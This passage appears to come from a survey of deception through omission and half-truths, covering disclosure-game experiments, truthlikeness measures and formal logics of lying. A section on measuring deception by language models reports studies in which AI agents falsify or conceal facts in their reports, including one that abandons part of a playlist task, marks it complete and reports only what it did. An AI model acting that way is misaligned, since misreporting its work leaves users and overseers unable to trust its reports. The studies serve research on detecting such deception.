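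Receivers partly allowed for selection. When shown a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average if it was the only ball drawn, but at 64% if the sender had drawn 50. If all senders showed their best ball, an A from 50 draws would give the receiver almost no information, since even the yellow urn produces at least one A 99.5% of the time, and the right answer would be close to 50%. Comparing messages of similar quality, receivers lowered their answers about two-thirds as much as they should have when the number of draws rose to 50.

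Some senders passed up the chance to mislead. With 50 balls drawn and three to show, 17% of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed bad ones when it was yellow. They earned about 51 points per round, compared with 65 for those who nearly always showed their best. Farina and colleagues call these senders deception averse. Because of them, the messages carried more information than they would in equilibrium.

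Hearers who expect omissions also make compulsory disclosure less useful than one might expect. In the version with one ball, a deception-averse sender might hide an A drawn from the yellow urn, so silence sometimes helped the receiver. Farina and colleagues simulated a rule that forced senders to show the ball. The correlation between the colour of the urn and the receiver's answer stayed at 0.32, or rose to 0.34 if they also assumed that receivers interpret compulsory evidence correctly on average. When senders have many balls to choose from, a rule that makes them show K balls has almost no effect because they already show that many.

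Good public news can make a hearer less suspicious of silence. Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, gave partially naive receivers a public signal related to the sender's information. The more favourable the signal, the less senders disclosed and the higher receivers guessed after silence. Receivers could know less than they would have without the signal. Similarly, a good reliability rating for a car model might make it easier for a seller to keep quiet about a particular car's faults.

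The experiment closest to the car seller's half-truth is in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, where senders could disclose some attributes and not others. Senders expected receivers to become more sceptical about the undisclosed attributes, particularly when they disclosed only one, but receivers did not. A buyer who reasoned like these receivers would hear about the cold start without wondering why the seller had picked that fact.

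Avoyan and Onuchic had groups of senders decide together whether to disclose a result. Receivers were sometimes too sceptical of the group's silence and sometimes not sceptical enough, so a modeller shouldn't assume that hearers always underreact to silence.

### Separate costs for untruth and for misleading

In a disclosure game, the speaker cannot state a falsehood but can leave things out without penalty. Real speakers may face a penalty for either, and it may depend on whether their words are false or on whether the hearer ends up misled. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) gives the speaker one penalty for saying something false and a separate one for misleading the hearer.

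Suppose a job applicant wants an employer to think as highly as possible of his ability. He has a private estimate of it, s, but the language he has to use is imperfect. The literally true report is s + x, where x is a discrepancy that he knows and the employer doesn't. For example, s + x could be his grades, which may make him look better or worse than he is. If he reports r, the employer arrives at an estimate P(r), and his payoff is

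P(r) − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P(r) − E)²

Here E is the best estimate of his ability given what he knows. The term with c penalizes departing from the literal truth, and the term with e penalizes leaving the employer with the wrong estimate. Bertomeu and Cheynel call c the lying cost, but it applies to any literal untruth, even one the speaker doesn't expect anyone to believe.

Their formulas give the following results if the applicant knows his ability exactly, ability and the discrepancy both have a variance of 1, and the discrepancy is zero on average:

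| Cost of untruth, c | Cost of misleading, e | Average exaggeration | Share of the employer's uncertainty that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 28% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.13 | 44% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 99 | 0.01% |

If only untruth lowers the applicant's utility, he reports his grades plus a fixed exaggeration. The employer expects the exaggeration and subtracts it, but she can't correct for the discrepancy between his grades and his ability because she doesn't know what it is. If misleading her also lowers his utility, he adjusts his report to cancel part of the discrepancy. For example, if his grades understate his ability, he exaggerates them a little more.

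This adjustment is itself literally false. Raising c, the penalty for false statements, discourages it, so he stays closer to his grades and passes on more of their error. When c rises from 1 to 4 in the table, he exaggerates much less, but his report becomes less informative, and the employer's remaining uncertainty rises from 28% to 44%.

Raising e has the opposite effect. He corrects more of the discrepancy, which makes his report more reliable and leaves the employer less uncertain. She therefore responds more strongly to the report, which makes exaggeration more rewarding. He exaggerates more, and she again subtracts the exaggeration.

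In the last row, the penalty for untruth is tiny and the applicant exaggerates enormously, yet the employer learns almost exactly how able he is. With no penalty, nothing makes his report depend on his grades, and it conveys no information in the equilibria that Bertomeu and Cheynel mainly study, where the report and the estimate follow straight-line formulas.

Huge exaggerations also bring the speaker large penalties. Bertomeu and Cheynel find that combining a very high penalty for misleading with some tolerance for untruth gets nearly all the information out of him with the smallest expected penalty. If the penalties can also interact, so that untruth carries a smaller penalty when it misleads nobody, his expected penalty can fall almost to zero.

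These results depend on the employer knowing how much to subtract. If she took the reports in the table at face value, raising e from 1 to 4 would increase her average error from 0.62 to 0.81. This is a serious limitation, because hearers in the disclosure experiments often failed to make a similar correction. The speaker in this model also always reports a number, so the results apply to omissions only indirectly. A penalty for untruth alone would not affect the car seller, who said nothing false, but a penalty for misleading would.

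### When the hearer should have known better

A judge may be tempted to say that the buyer should have seen through the seller's omission. The unravelling argument supports this only under certain conditions:

- **She knew what he could have told her.** A buyer who has never heard of timing belts can't learn anything from a seller's silence about them.
- **She had good reason to think he knew the answer.** Even a 10% chance that he had no evidence raises the value of silence from 1 to 1.46 in the example with four qualities.
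- **He could have proved a good answer cheaply, and she knew it.** Otherwise, an honest seller with a good engine might also have kept quiet.
- **She could rely on him not to say anything false.** If sellers can lie freely, a claim that the engine has been fine is worth little, and so a seller's failure to make it tells her little.
- **She knew what he wanted her to believe.** Otherwise, she can't tell which facts he would want to hide.
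- **She could tell that something was missing.** In the urn experiment, receivers knew how many balls the sender had drawn. Someone reading a newspaper or an advertisement usually doesn't know how much material the writer had to choose from.

Suppose the buyer asked the seller directly about engine trouble, and knew he had owned the car for years and could easily have shown her a clean service record. She then had good reason to be suspicious when he talked about the cold start instead. If he was a dealer who might have bought the car two days earlier, she had much less reason to be. If she never asked about the engine, she may not have noticed that he had left anything out.

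Even when all six conditions hold, the argument describes an ideally sceptical hearer. Students who knew the rules and had already played 15 rounds with full feedback still overestimated by 10 to 15 points when the sender showed them nothing. A judge who wants to know what an ordinary buyer would have concluded needs evidence about ordinary buyers. Even if the buyer should have been more careful, the seller was not necessarily honest, since he may have kept quiet about the repairs because he expected her not to notice.

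## Measuring how far a report misleads

We need a measure to say which of two reports misleads more, or how much an omission matters. Some measures compare the report with the facts, and others track the hearer's beliefs or decisions.

### Counting omissions and falsehoods

The simplest measure counts the truths that a report omits and the falsehoods that it adds. Here are five of the reports the car seller could give:

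| What the seller tells the buyer | Omissions | Falsehoods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five facts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything except the repairs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Everything else, but he denies the repairs | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the cold start | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Nothing | 5 | 0 | 5 |

By this count, the seller's actual answer is twice as bad as denying the repairs and telling the truth about everything else. Leaving out only the worn tyres is just as bad as leaving out only the repairs. We could give the repairs more weight, but no positive weights would detect a half-truth. Mentioning the cold start always improves the score, even though that is what misleads the buyer.

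### Popper's definition of closeness to the truth

The philosopher Karl Popper needed a measure of closeness to the truth for another purpose. He thought that even our best scientific theories are probably false, and wanted to explain how replacing one false theory with another could still be progress. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains, he compared everything that follows from each theory. The true consequences are its truth content, and the false ones are its falsity content. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if:

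1. A's truth content includes all of B's,
2. B's falsity content includes all of A's, and
3. the two theories differ in at least one of these contents.

We can apply the same definition to reports. It works for reports without falsehoods, because the report that implies more truths is closer to the truth. But David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved in 1974 that the definition never ranks one false theory as closer to the truth than another.

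To see why, suppose that A and B each imply at least one falsehood, and that A is closer to the truth. Then either A implies a truth that B doesn't, or B implies a falsehood that A doesn't. Both are impossible:

- **A implies a truth *a* that B doesn't.** Let *f* be any falsehood that A implies. Then A also implies "*a* and *f*", which is false. B doesn't imply this, because it would then imply *a*. So A has a false consequence that B lacks, which breaks the second condition. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why Popper’s definition of truthlikeness fails* begins its proof in this way.)
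- **B implies a falsehood *g* that A doesn't.** Again, let *f* be any falsehood that A implies. "If *f* then *g*" is true, because *f* is false. B implies it, because B implies *g*. A doesn't, because A implies *f* and would then also imply *g*. So B has a true consequence that A lacks, which breaks the first condition.

Suppose one seller is wrong only about the repairs and another is wrong about all five facts. The first seller's report implies that the car drove well in the cold and has had no engine trouble. This is false and doesn't follow from the second seller's report, so Popper's definition doesn't rank the first report above the second. Counting consequences doesn't rank it higher either, because each report implies 2³⁰ true propositions (a little over a billion) and the same number of false ones.

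Comparing only the truth contents of two false theories, as Popper was tempted to do, always ranks the logically stronger one as closer to the truth. By this measure, a seller who had falsely denied the repairs could get closer to the truth by also lying about who used to own the car. Philosophers call this the child's play objection.

### Distances that depend on vocabulary

Tichý suggested measuring the distance between possible worlds instead, by counting the basic questions on which they differ. A seller who is wrong only about the repairs is then at distance 1 from the truth, and one who is wrong about everything is at distance 5.

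If a report leaves several worlds open, we can average their distances, so that each omission counts as half an error. Reporting only the cold start scores 2, silence scores 2.5, and denying the repairs while telling the truth about everything else scores 1. Unlike the simple count, this average can rank a true statement below silence. "Either all five facts are true or exactly one of them is" scores about 3.3, because it leaves open the actual world and five others at distance 4. The seller's half-truth still scores better than silence. Philosophers disagree about whether averaging is the right method.

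Miller had a more basic objection, which is that the distances depend on the vocabulary. Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy. We can also describe the weather with two new words. It is "minnesotan" if it is either both hot and rainy or neither, and "arizonan" if it is either both hot and windy or neither. The actual weather is therefore hot, minnesotan and arizonan. Here are three false forecasts in both vocabularies:

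| Forecast | Errors | The same forecast in the new words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

The best forecast in one vocabulary is the worst in the other. We can't reject the new words on logical grounds, even though they look contrived, because someone who grew up with them could define "rainy" as "either both hot and minnesotan or neither".

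One reply is that some properties are more fundamental than others, and that we should count errors about the more fundamental ones. Tichý replies instead that the two vocabularies describe different spaces of possibilities, so the forecasts in each row don't mean the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Tichý's reply makes it hard to compare people who use different vocabularies.

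The problem also arises with ordinary words. Suppose a company has sales of 100, costs of 80 and a profit of 20. One false report gives sales of 110 and costs of 90, which implies a profit of 20. Another gives sales of 110 and costs of 80, which implies a profit of 30. If we count errors about sales and costs, the first report has two and the second has one. If we count errors about sales and profit, the first has one and the second has two. The best solution is probably to count errors in the quantities that the hearer needs. An investor who cares about profit is better off with the first report.

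### Scoring the hearer's beliefs

A half-truth contains no errors to count, so we have to detect it by looking at what the hearer believes. The simplest score is the probability she assigns to the truth. When the seller mentioned the cold start, the naive buyer's probability of recent engine trouble fell from 0.30 to 0.22.

We can also use the logarithm of this probability. If the hearer gives the truth a probability p, her surprise on learning it is −log₂ p bits. It is 0 if she was certain of the truth, 1 if she gave it a probability of one half, and infinite if she had ruled it out. The seller's remark raises the buyer's surprise from 1.74 to 2.17 bits, so it misleads her by 0.43 bits.

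The logarithm gives more weight to confident mistakes. A fall from 0.50 to 0.40 is a loss of 0.32 bits, while a fall from 0.11 to 0.01 is a loss of 3.46 bits. The logarithm also lets us add up the effects of successive statements. If the hearer loses 2 bits from one statement and gains 1 from the next, she loses 1 bit from the report as a whole.

Both scores depend on which truth we score the hearer's belief in. If we choose a complete description of the world, no true report taken at face value counts as misleading, because it never lowers the probability of the actual world. To count the car seller's report as misleading, we have to score the hearer's belief about engine trouble.

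Measuring only belief in the truth can also miss damage to other beliefs. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* considers a definition on which a signal is deceptive if it lowers the log-probability of the true state and benefits the sender. In its example, a firefly explores part of a forest that contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. Mates flash to attract the firefly, and predators imitate the flash. If the firefly's species has adapted to this, a flash raises its probability of a mate to 2/3 and of a predator to 1/3. A predator's flash therefore doubles the probability of the true state, so it isn't deceptive on this definition, even if the firefly approaches and gets eaten.

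A commenter on the post gave a similar example. Someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. She asks a witness who knows where it is. Two-thirds of witnesses want to help, and the rest want to send her the wrong way. The object is in the north, but a hostile witness tells her it is in the south. Her probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, because she knows the witness may be hostile. But her probability for south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, so she walks south.

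### Choosing a baseline

Measuring a change in belief also requires a baseline. The obvious candidates are what the hearer would have believed after hearing nothing, after seeing the full record, or after receiving the best message the speaker could have sent.

The choice can reverse the verdict. The forum post *Formalizing Deception* describes a police officer, Alice, who is questioning a murder suspect called Bob. Suppose that Bob is innocent, and that Alice starts out at even odds. The record contains two facts:

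- Bob was the last person anyone saw with the victim. This is four times as likely if he is guilty.
- A neighbour saw him at home that evening. This is three times as likely if he is innocent.

If Alice treats the facts as independent, takes them at face value and reads nothing into silence, she ends up with these beliefs:

| What Bob tells Alice | Her probability that he is innocent | Compared with silence | Compared with the full record | Compared with the best message |
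|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | Same | Better | Worse |
| Only that he was with the victim | 0.20 | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Only that the neighbour saw him | 0.75 | Better | Better | Same |
| Both facts | 0.43 | Worse | Same | Worse |

Bob's full and honest account misleads Alice under two of the three baselines. The only report that doesn't mislead her under any of them is the one that leaves out the fact that looks bad for him.

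Sobel uses the best available message as the baseline and objects to using the hearer's earlier beliefs, because every message available to the speaker may leave the hearer worse off than before. Using earlier beliefs as the baseline would also make partial disclosure look too good. If the seller mentioned that the car had spent Monday at Rossi's, and this raised the buyer's probability of engine trouble from 0.30 to 0.50, she would know more than before, but he could have removed all doubt by telling her about the repairs.

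Her earlier beliefs may also differ from what she would believe if she were told nothing. In the disclosure game where half the sellers had no evidence, the seller's silence alone lowered the buyer's estimate of quality.

The full record is usually the best baseline for judging omissions, because it isolates the effect of what the speaker left out or changed. By this baseline, the car seller misleads the buyer, since the full record would have made the buyer certain about the repairs. A speaker who has told everything never counts as misleading. Bob doesn't either if he mentions only the neighbour, but in that case his omission has brought Alice closer to the truth.

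### Lying without deceiving, and deceiving without lying

Sobel defines lying without referring to the hearer. Each message has an accepted meaning, a set of possible states of the world. A message is a lie if the actual state, as far as the speaker knows, is not in that set. It is true if the state is in the set, and it is the whole truth if the set contains nothing else.

This definition leaves out the intention to deceive, which many philosophers require. In support of the definition, Sobel cites an experiment by Coleman and Kay, who wrote eight stories covering every combination of three features: the statement is false, the speaker believes that it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. The four stories that people most often classified as lies were those in which the speaker believed the statement was false.

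Deception, in contrast, depends on the hearer's beliefs. Let μₘ be the probabilities that the hearer gives to the possible states after message m. In a state θ, m is deceptive if the speaker could have sent another message n such that

μₘ = p μₙ + (1 − p) ρ

where p is at least 0 but less than 1, μₙ gives θ some probability, and ρ gives it none. In other words, m leaves the hearer with a mixture of the beliefs she would have had after n and beliefs that rule out the truth. If she still gives the truth some probability, this means that it has lost ground to at least one alternative and gained on none.

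An inflated letter of recommendation can be a lie without being deceptive. Suppose referees always call competent candidates "outstanding" and outstanding ones "the best in a decade", and employers know this. An employer who reads "outstanding" correctly concludes that the candidate is competent. Since no other message could give her more accurate beliefs, the letter doesn't deceive her.

A seller can deceive a buyer without lying, by staying silent about a product's quality. In the disclosure game just mentioned, a buyer who hears nothing gives qualities 1 to 4 the probabilities 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If the quality is 1 and the seller could have proved it, his silence fits the definition of deception. Disclosure would have made the buyer certain of quality 1, so p is 1/3, and ρ gives qualities 2, 3 and 4 the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

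A hearer who ignores the speaker can't be deceived under this definition, because every message leaves her with the same beliefs. If the speaker has a finite number of possible messages, at least one isn't deceptive.

Whether Bob's full account is deceptive depends on how finely we divide the states. If there are only two, guilty and innocent, it is deceptive, because mentioning only the neighbour would have left Alice with better beliefs. If the states also specify which evidence exists, each true statement rules out some states and leaves the odds between the others unchanged, so no selection from the record could leave Alice with better beliefs than the whole record would. Bob's full account is then no longer deceptive compared with any other true report. But every omission is now deceptive, including the car seller's failure to mention the tyres, because it leaves open a state that the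 speaker could have ruled out.

### Ordering beliefs by the harm they do

Many of these omissions don't matter because they wouldn't change what the hearer does. Sobel calls a message damaging if another message would have led the hearer to a decision that is better for her in the actual state. The US Federal Trade Commission's definition of deception includes a similar requirement. The practice must mislead consumers who act reasonably, and the effect must be material.

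*On the Relation Between Damage and Deception* (Sobel, 2023) relates damage to how far beliefs are from the truth. There are many ways to define "further from the truth", each suited to a particular kind of decision. Under each definition, one set of beliefs is further from the truth than another exactly when it never leads to better decisions of that kind and sometimes leads to worse ones.

Suppose the car has a minor fault, and the buyer gives probabilities of 0.4 to no fault, 0.2 to a minor fault and 0.4 to a major fault. The seller truthfully tells her that the car has passed an inspection. The inspection catches five out of six major faults but no minor ones, so her probabilities become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Whether this misleads her depends on what she has to decide:

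| The buyer's decision | What matters | Effect of the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to buy, if she wants no faults at all | Probability of no fault rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | Further from the truth |
| Whether to buy, if she would accept a minor fault | Probability of no major fault rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | Closer to the truth |
| Which repair to plan for, if only the right plan is of any use | A minor fault gains on a major one and keeps the same odds against no fault | Closer to the truth |
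| Any decision at all | The alternatives would have to gain or lose in the same proportion | No ranking |

The remark raises the probability she gives to the truth from 0.2 to 0.3, so it counts as an improvement under the logarithmic score. In Sobel's scheme, that score suits hearers whose payoff is logarithmic. It is the wrong score for a buyer who wants a car without faults and will buy if she thinks the car is more likely than not to have none. The remark leads her to buy a car she should have turned down.

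The last row uses the strictest ordering, which Sobel calls strong deception. It counts beliefs as worse only if they can harm a hearer whatever her preferences are, so it usually can't rank two sets of beliefs. A looser ordering ranks more pairs, but we need to know more about the hearer to justify it.

Sobel applies these ideas to Federal Trade Commission cases. Kellogg's advertisements for Frosted Mini-Wheats cited a study and claimed that children who ate the cereal were 20% more attentive than children who had no breakfast. The commission argued that the claim was not literally false but was misleading, because half of the children in the study showed no increase in attentiveness. In Sobel's analysis, the advertisements were deceptive because they gave an inaccurate impression of the benefits when the company could have described the evidence in full, and they were damaging because they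 led parents to buy too much cereal.

Sobel notes that a hearer can do better on average in an equilibrium where the speaker sometimes deceives her than in one where she ignores him.

### Honest but unlucky evidence

Bob's case is a useful test for other definitions because his evidence is honest but happens to support the wrong conclusion. *Formalizing Deception* proposes a criterion based on an imaginary observer, Judy, who wants what Alice wants but also knows whether Bob is guilty and how each observation affects Alice's decision. A set of observations is deceptive if Judy would prefer Alice to decide without seeing them.

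Suppose Alice convicts if she thinks guilt is more likely than innocence. After hearing both facts, she puts the probability of Bob's guilt at 0.57 and convicts him. If she forgot that he had been the last person with the victim, the probability would fall to 0.25 and she would let him go. Judy would therefore remove that fact, so it fails the criterion even though Bob reported it honestly. The post acknowledges this problem with what it calls "inconvenient truths".

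The criterion also has to apply to sets of observations, not just single ones. If two witnesses mistakenly identify Bob, either identification may be enough to convict him. Removing just one then doesn't change the verdict, so only the pair counts as deceptive under the criterion.

The criterion can detect the misleading truth in a half-truth, but not a plain omission. In the car example, Judy would remove the seller's remark about the cold start if it persuaded the buyer to buy. If the seller had said nothing and the buyer had bought the car anyway, Judy would have nothing to remove.

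The measure can also fail to count a lie as deceptive. In a commenter's example, Alice believes that there is an invisible dragon in her garage. Bob tells her, falsely, that dragons can't stand the smell of motor oil. Since there is a puddle of oil on the garage floor, she stops believing in the dragon. Bob has lied, but Alice's beliefs are now more accurate. Ruling out such lies requires a separate rule against lying.

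Another proposal defines deception as misinformation that the speaker expects to cause. A statement is deceptive if the speaker expects it to make the hearer more surprised by the truth. If the speaker gives each state x a probability s(x), and the statement changes the hearer's probability from q(x) to q′(x), the statement is deceptive when

Σ s(x) log₂ [q′(x) / q(x)] < 0

This protects an honest witness who doesn't know whether Bob is guilty. Suppose she saw him with the victim, and starts from the same even odds as Alice. Having seen this, she gives innocence a probability of 0.2, and she expects Alice to do the same when she hears about it. By the formula, she expects to reduce Alice's surprise by

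0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits

Because Bob is in fact innocent, her statement increases Alice's surprise by 1.32 bits. But the speaker couldn't have expected this, so her statement isn't deceptive under the definition. The same is true of any speaker who shares the hearer's starting point, reports everything she has learned and expects the hearer to interpret it as she does.

The definition does count Bob as deceptive if he volunteers the same fact. He knows that he is innocent, so he can foresee that the fact will move Alice further from the truth. If he also mentions the neighbour, her probability that he is innocent still falls from 0.50 to 0.43. Even his full account therefore counts as deceptive, because he can foresee this fall. Comparing his account with the full record instead of with silence would fix this, because Bob would no longer expect it to leave Alice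 further from the truth than the baseline would.

If we counted a statement as deceptive whenever the speaker expects it to move the hearer away from the speaker's own opinion, we would misclassify some honest statements. For example, a patient who describes strange symptoms to a cardiologist may expect the cardiologist to become confident of a diagnosis that the patient thinks unlikely. The patient isn't being deceptive, and expects the cardiologist to end up closer to the truth.

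### Measuring deception by language models

Researchers have used both kinds of measure on language models. Abdulhai and colleagues, who code each fact as true, false or omitted, measure what happens to the listener's beliefs. They call their measure belief misalignment. If φ is the row of true values, b₀ and bₙ are the listener's beliefs before the conversation and after the speaker's n messages, and |φ − b| is the sum of the differences over all the facts, then it is

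(|φ − bₙ| − |φ − b₀|) / n

The baseline is what the listener believed at the start. In the formal model, the listener is naive and treats each stated fact as very probably true, so an omission leaves the corresponding belief unchanged. Suppose the car buyer starts with a probability of 0.5 for each of the five facts and fully believes whatever the seller tells her. Her beliefs start at a distance of 2.5 from the truth:

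| What the seller tells her in one message | Distance afterwards | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Only a denial of the repairs | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Nothing about the five facts | 2.5 | 0 |
| Only the cold start | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Everything else, but he denies the repairs | 1.0 | −1.5 |

The half-truth scores better than silence, and the last report scores best because its four truths outweigh the falsehood. In the experiments, however, a language model estimated the listener's beliefs from the conversation, so its estimates could also reflect what the listener might infer. Even then, the seller's half-truth would get a positive score only if the cold start lowered the buyer's other probabilities by more than 0.5 in total.

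Abdulhai and colleagues had eight models take part in four kinds of conversation: selling a house viewing, giving nutrition advice, asking for a charitable donation and bargaining over a set of items. They then asked 20 people to rate how deceptive 60 of the conversations were, and compared the ratings with five automated measures:

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
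| Size of the change in the listener's beliefs, in either direction | 0.738 |
| Share of messages that a model judges deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of messages that a model judges false | 0.609 |
| A model's rating of each message from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

The models were not told to deceive, but the judge model classified about 26% of their messages as deceptive. Most of the models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, are now well out of date.

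Abdulhai and colleagues also used belief misalignment to train a small Llama model in the house-selling task. The trained model's misalignment score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-following version, a reduction of 77.6%. It also did the task less well, scoring 0.40 compared with 0.53. A model trained on this measure could in principle improve its misalignment score by adding harmless truths to a misleading message, for the reason the car example shows.

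Most tests of language models don't measure omissions. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion, their term for misleading with technically true statements. They surveyed 50 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). All 50 tested for fabrication, nine tested for omission, and three touched on pragmatic distortion, though none as its main subject. To test for omission, researchers have to specify what the model should have said, and to test for distortion, they have to judge what people would infer.

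Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tried to elicit fabrication, omission and distortion from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each scenario gave the model a fact, a reason to hide it and a related question. Another model, GPT-4.1 Mini, scored the answers from 0 to 100 for fabrication and omission. Without any instruction to deceive, the model averaged 6.2 for fabrication in scenarios designed to encourage it and 49.7 for omission in a separate set of scenarios. Distortion was so hard to elicit that Luikham left it out of the results.

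The omission scores may be somewhat too high. When Luikham labelled 120 answers by hand, the judge agreed with the labels 85% of the time on fabrication and 82% on omission. It sometimes marked an answer down for leaving out a detail the user didn't need. In effect, it was comparing the answer with the whole record instead of the part relevant to the question.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, use a stricter test for omission. They gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase or tidying an inbox, and put them under pressure with obstacles or conflicting instructions. There were 477 versions of the tasks. A judging model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared each report to the user with a log of what the agent had seen and done. It counted an omission as concealment only if:

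- the missing fact was material,
- the agent already knew it when it wrote the report, and
- the report implied that it was complete, or should have disclosed the fact for some other reason.

In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add some songs to a playlist and remove others. It made the additions but abandoned the removals after receiving a notice that threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the task as complete and reported only the additions. Its statements about the additions were true, but the user would have concluded that it had finished the job.

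Rates of deception ranged from none in 472 runs for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across all nine models, the judge reached a clear verdict on 4,080 runs and found deception in 424, or about 10%. It assigned a type to 414 of these:

| Type of deception | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification, a claim that the log contradicts | 343 | 83% |
| Concealment of a known, material fact | 69 | 17% |
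| Equivocation, or evasive wording about a known problem | 2 | 0.5% |

These shares partly reflect the method. The judge gave each misleading event a single main type, so a report that contained both a falsehood and an omission might count only as falsification. To classify an event as an omission, the judge also had to show that the agent already knew the missing fact, whereas for falsification it only had to show that the log contradicted the claim. Unlike Abdulhai and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues didn't measure a listener's beliefs, so their results show how often reports departed from the log but not how far they would have misled a user.

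## Establishing what the speaker believed and intended

If the car seller and the dealer who has owned the car for two days both mention the cold start, only the seller tells a half-truth, because he knows about the repairs and wants the buyer to think there were none. Sakama and colleagues express such differences in a logic with three operators, written here with s for the speaker and h for the hearer:

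- Bₛφ means that the speaker believes φ, and Bₕφ means that the hearer does.
- Iφ means that the speaker intends φ to be true.
- Cφ means that the speaker communicates φ to the hearer, in words or in some other way.

We can put one operator inside another. I Bₕφ means the speaker intends the hearer to believe φ, and BₛBₕφ means the speaker thinks the hearer believes it. The position of the negation sign also matters. Bₛ¬φ means the speaker believes φ is false, while ¬Bₛφ only means he doesn't believe φ, which is also true of someone with no opinion.

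Bₛφ is true if φ is true in every possible world compatible with what the speaker believes, and the other operators work in the same way. The logic also makes strong assumptions. It assumes that people believe, intend and communicate everything that follows logically from what they believe, intend and communicate, and that nobody believes, intends or communicates a contradiction. It also assumes that speakers are always right about which things they believe, intend and communicate.

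### Lies, bullshit and withholding

Three of the definitions are short:

| Act | Definition | In the car sale |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about σ | Cσ ∧ Bₛ¬σ ∧ I Bₕσ | The seller says there were no repairs. He believes this is false and wants the buyer to believe it. |
| Bullshitting about σ | Cσ ∧ ¬Bₛσ ∧ ¬Bₛ¬σ | The dealer says there were no repairs, but has no idea whether there were. |
| Withholding σ | ¬Cσ ∧ Bₛσ ∧ I ¬Bₕσ | The seller knows about the repairs and doesn't mention them, because he doesn't want the buyer to know. |

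"Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without concern for the truth. It doesn't require an intention to convince anyone. A financial consultant paid by the hour may recommend stocks without knowing whether they are a good investment or caring whether the client believes the recommendation. A salesperson on commission who praises an unfamiliar product wants customers to believe the praise, and Sakama and colleagues call this intentional bullshit.

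They prove that anyone who says σ and wants the hearer to believe it is being sincere, lying or bullshitting. To tell which, we only need to know whether the speaker believed σ, its negation or neither.

A lie under this definition doesn't have to be false. In *Lying, Deception and Strategic Omission*, Icard (2019) tested whether people agree, using stories in which John tells a colleague what the capital of Canada is. When John tried to deceive the colleague but happened to say something true, 71% of participants (17 of 24) said he had lied. This rose to 90% when his statement was false. When John made an honest mistake, only 8% said he had lied. The groups were small, but the speaker's honesty affected participants' judgments much more than whether the statement was true.

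The speaker may also want to deceive the hearer only about the speaker's own beliefs. Suppose a crime boss finds out that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent, and tells the agent that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss can't expect the agent to believe this, but he can hope the agent will think that the boss believes it. Sakama and colleagues cover such cases with a second definition of lying, which replaces I Bₕσ with I BₕBₛσ.

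### John's permanent job

The definition of a half-truth has eight conditions, and Sakama and colleagues illustrate it with another couple called John and Mary. John wants to marry Mary and tells her that he has got a permanent position at a company. He doesn't tell her that the company is almost bankrupt. Let σ be the proposition that he has a permanent position, and δ the proposition that he will have a stable income:

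| Condition | What it means for John |
|---|---|
| Cσ | He tells Mary about the position. |
| Bₛσ | He believes he has it. |
| I Bₕσ | He wants her to believe it too. |
| ¬BₛBₕδ | He doesn't think she already believes that his income will be stable. |
| BₛBₕ(σ → δ) | He thinks she believes that if the position is permanent, the income will be stable. |
| Bₛ¬δ | He believes that his income won't be stable. |
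| ¬C¬δ | He doesn't tell her this. |
| I Bₕδ | He wants her to believe that his income will be stable. |

For the car seller, σ is the cold start (b) and δ is the absence of repairs (¬d). The dealer doesn't meet the sixth condition because he doesn't believe there were any repairs.

Sakama and colleagues treat the marriage as John's further objective and leave it out of the definition. This objective need not involve a falsehood, since Mary may well come to believe correctly that she will marry him. The car seller's further objective is the sale. Proving that he wanted to sell the car therefore shows that he had a motive, but not that he wanted the buyer to believe something false.

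The last condition excludes a speaker who foresees the false conclusion without intending it. Suppose the buyer asks only whether the car starts in the cold. The seller says yes, realises that she will probably conclude that the engine has been fine, and doesn't care whether she does. He has neither told a half-truth nor withheld the repairs, because both definitions require an intention about her beliefs. If he changed the subject whenever she asked about repairs, or hid the bills, that would be evidence of such an intention.

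The fourth condition is harder to justify. If the buyer remarks that the engine has obviously never given any trouble, the seller knows that she already believes δ. If he then encourages her by mentioning the cold start, the definition doesn't count this as a half-truth, even though he is using a true statement to keep her in a false belief. A modeller who wants to include such cases should drop the condition.

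### What the definitions imply

A speaker who lies about σ also withholds ¬σ. The proof has one step for each part of the definition of withholding:

1. He communicates σ. Since nobody communicates a contradiction, he doesn't communicate ¬σ.
2. He believes ¬σ, by the definition of lying.
3. He wants the hearer to believe σ. Since she can't believe both, he also wants her not to believe ¬σ.

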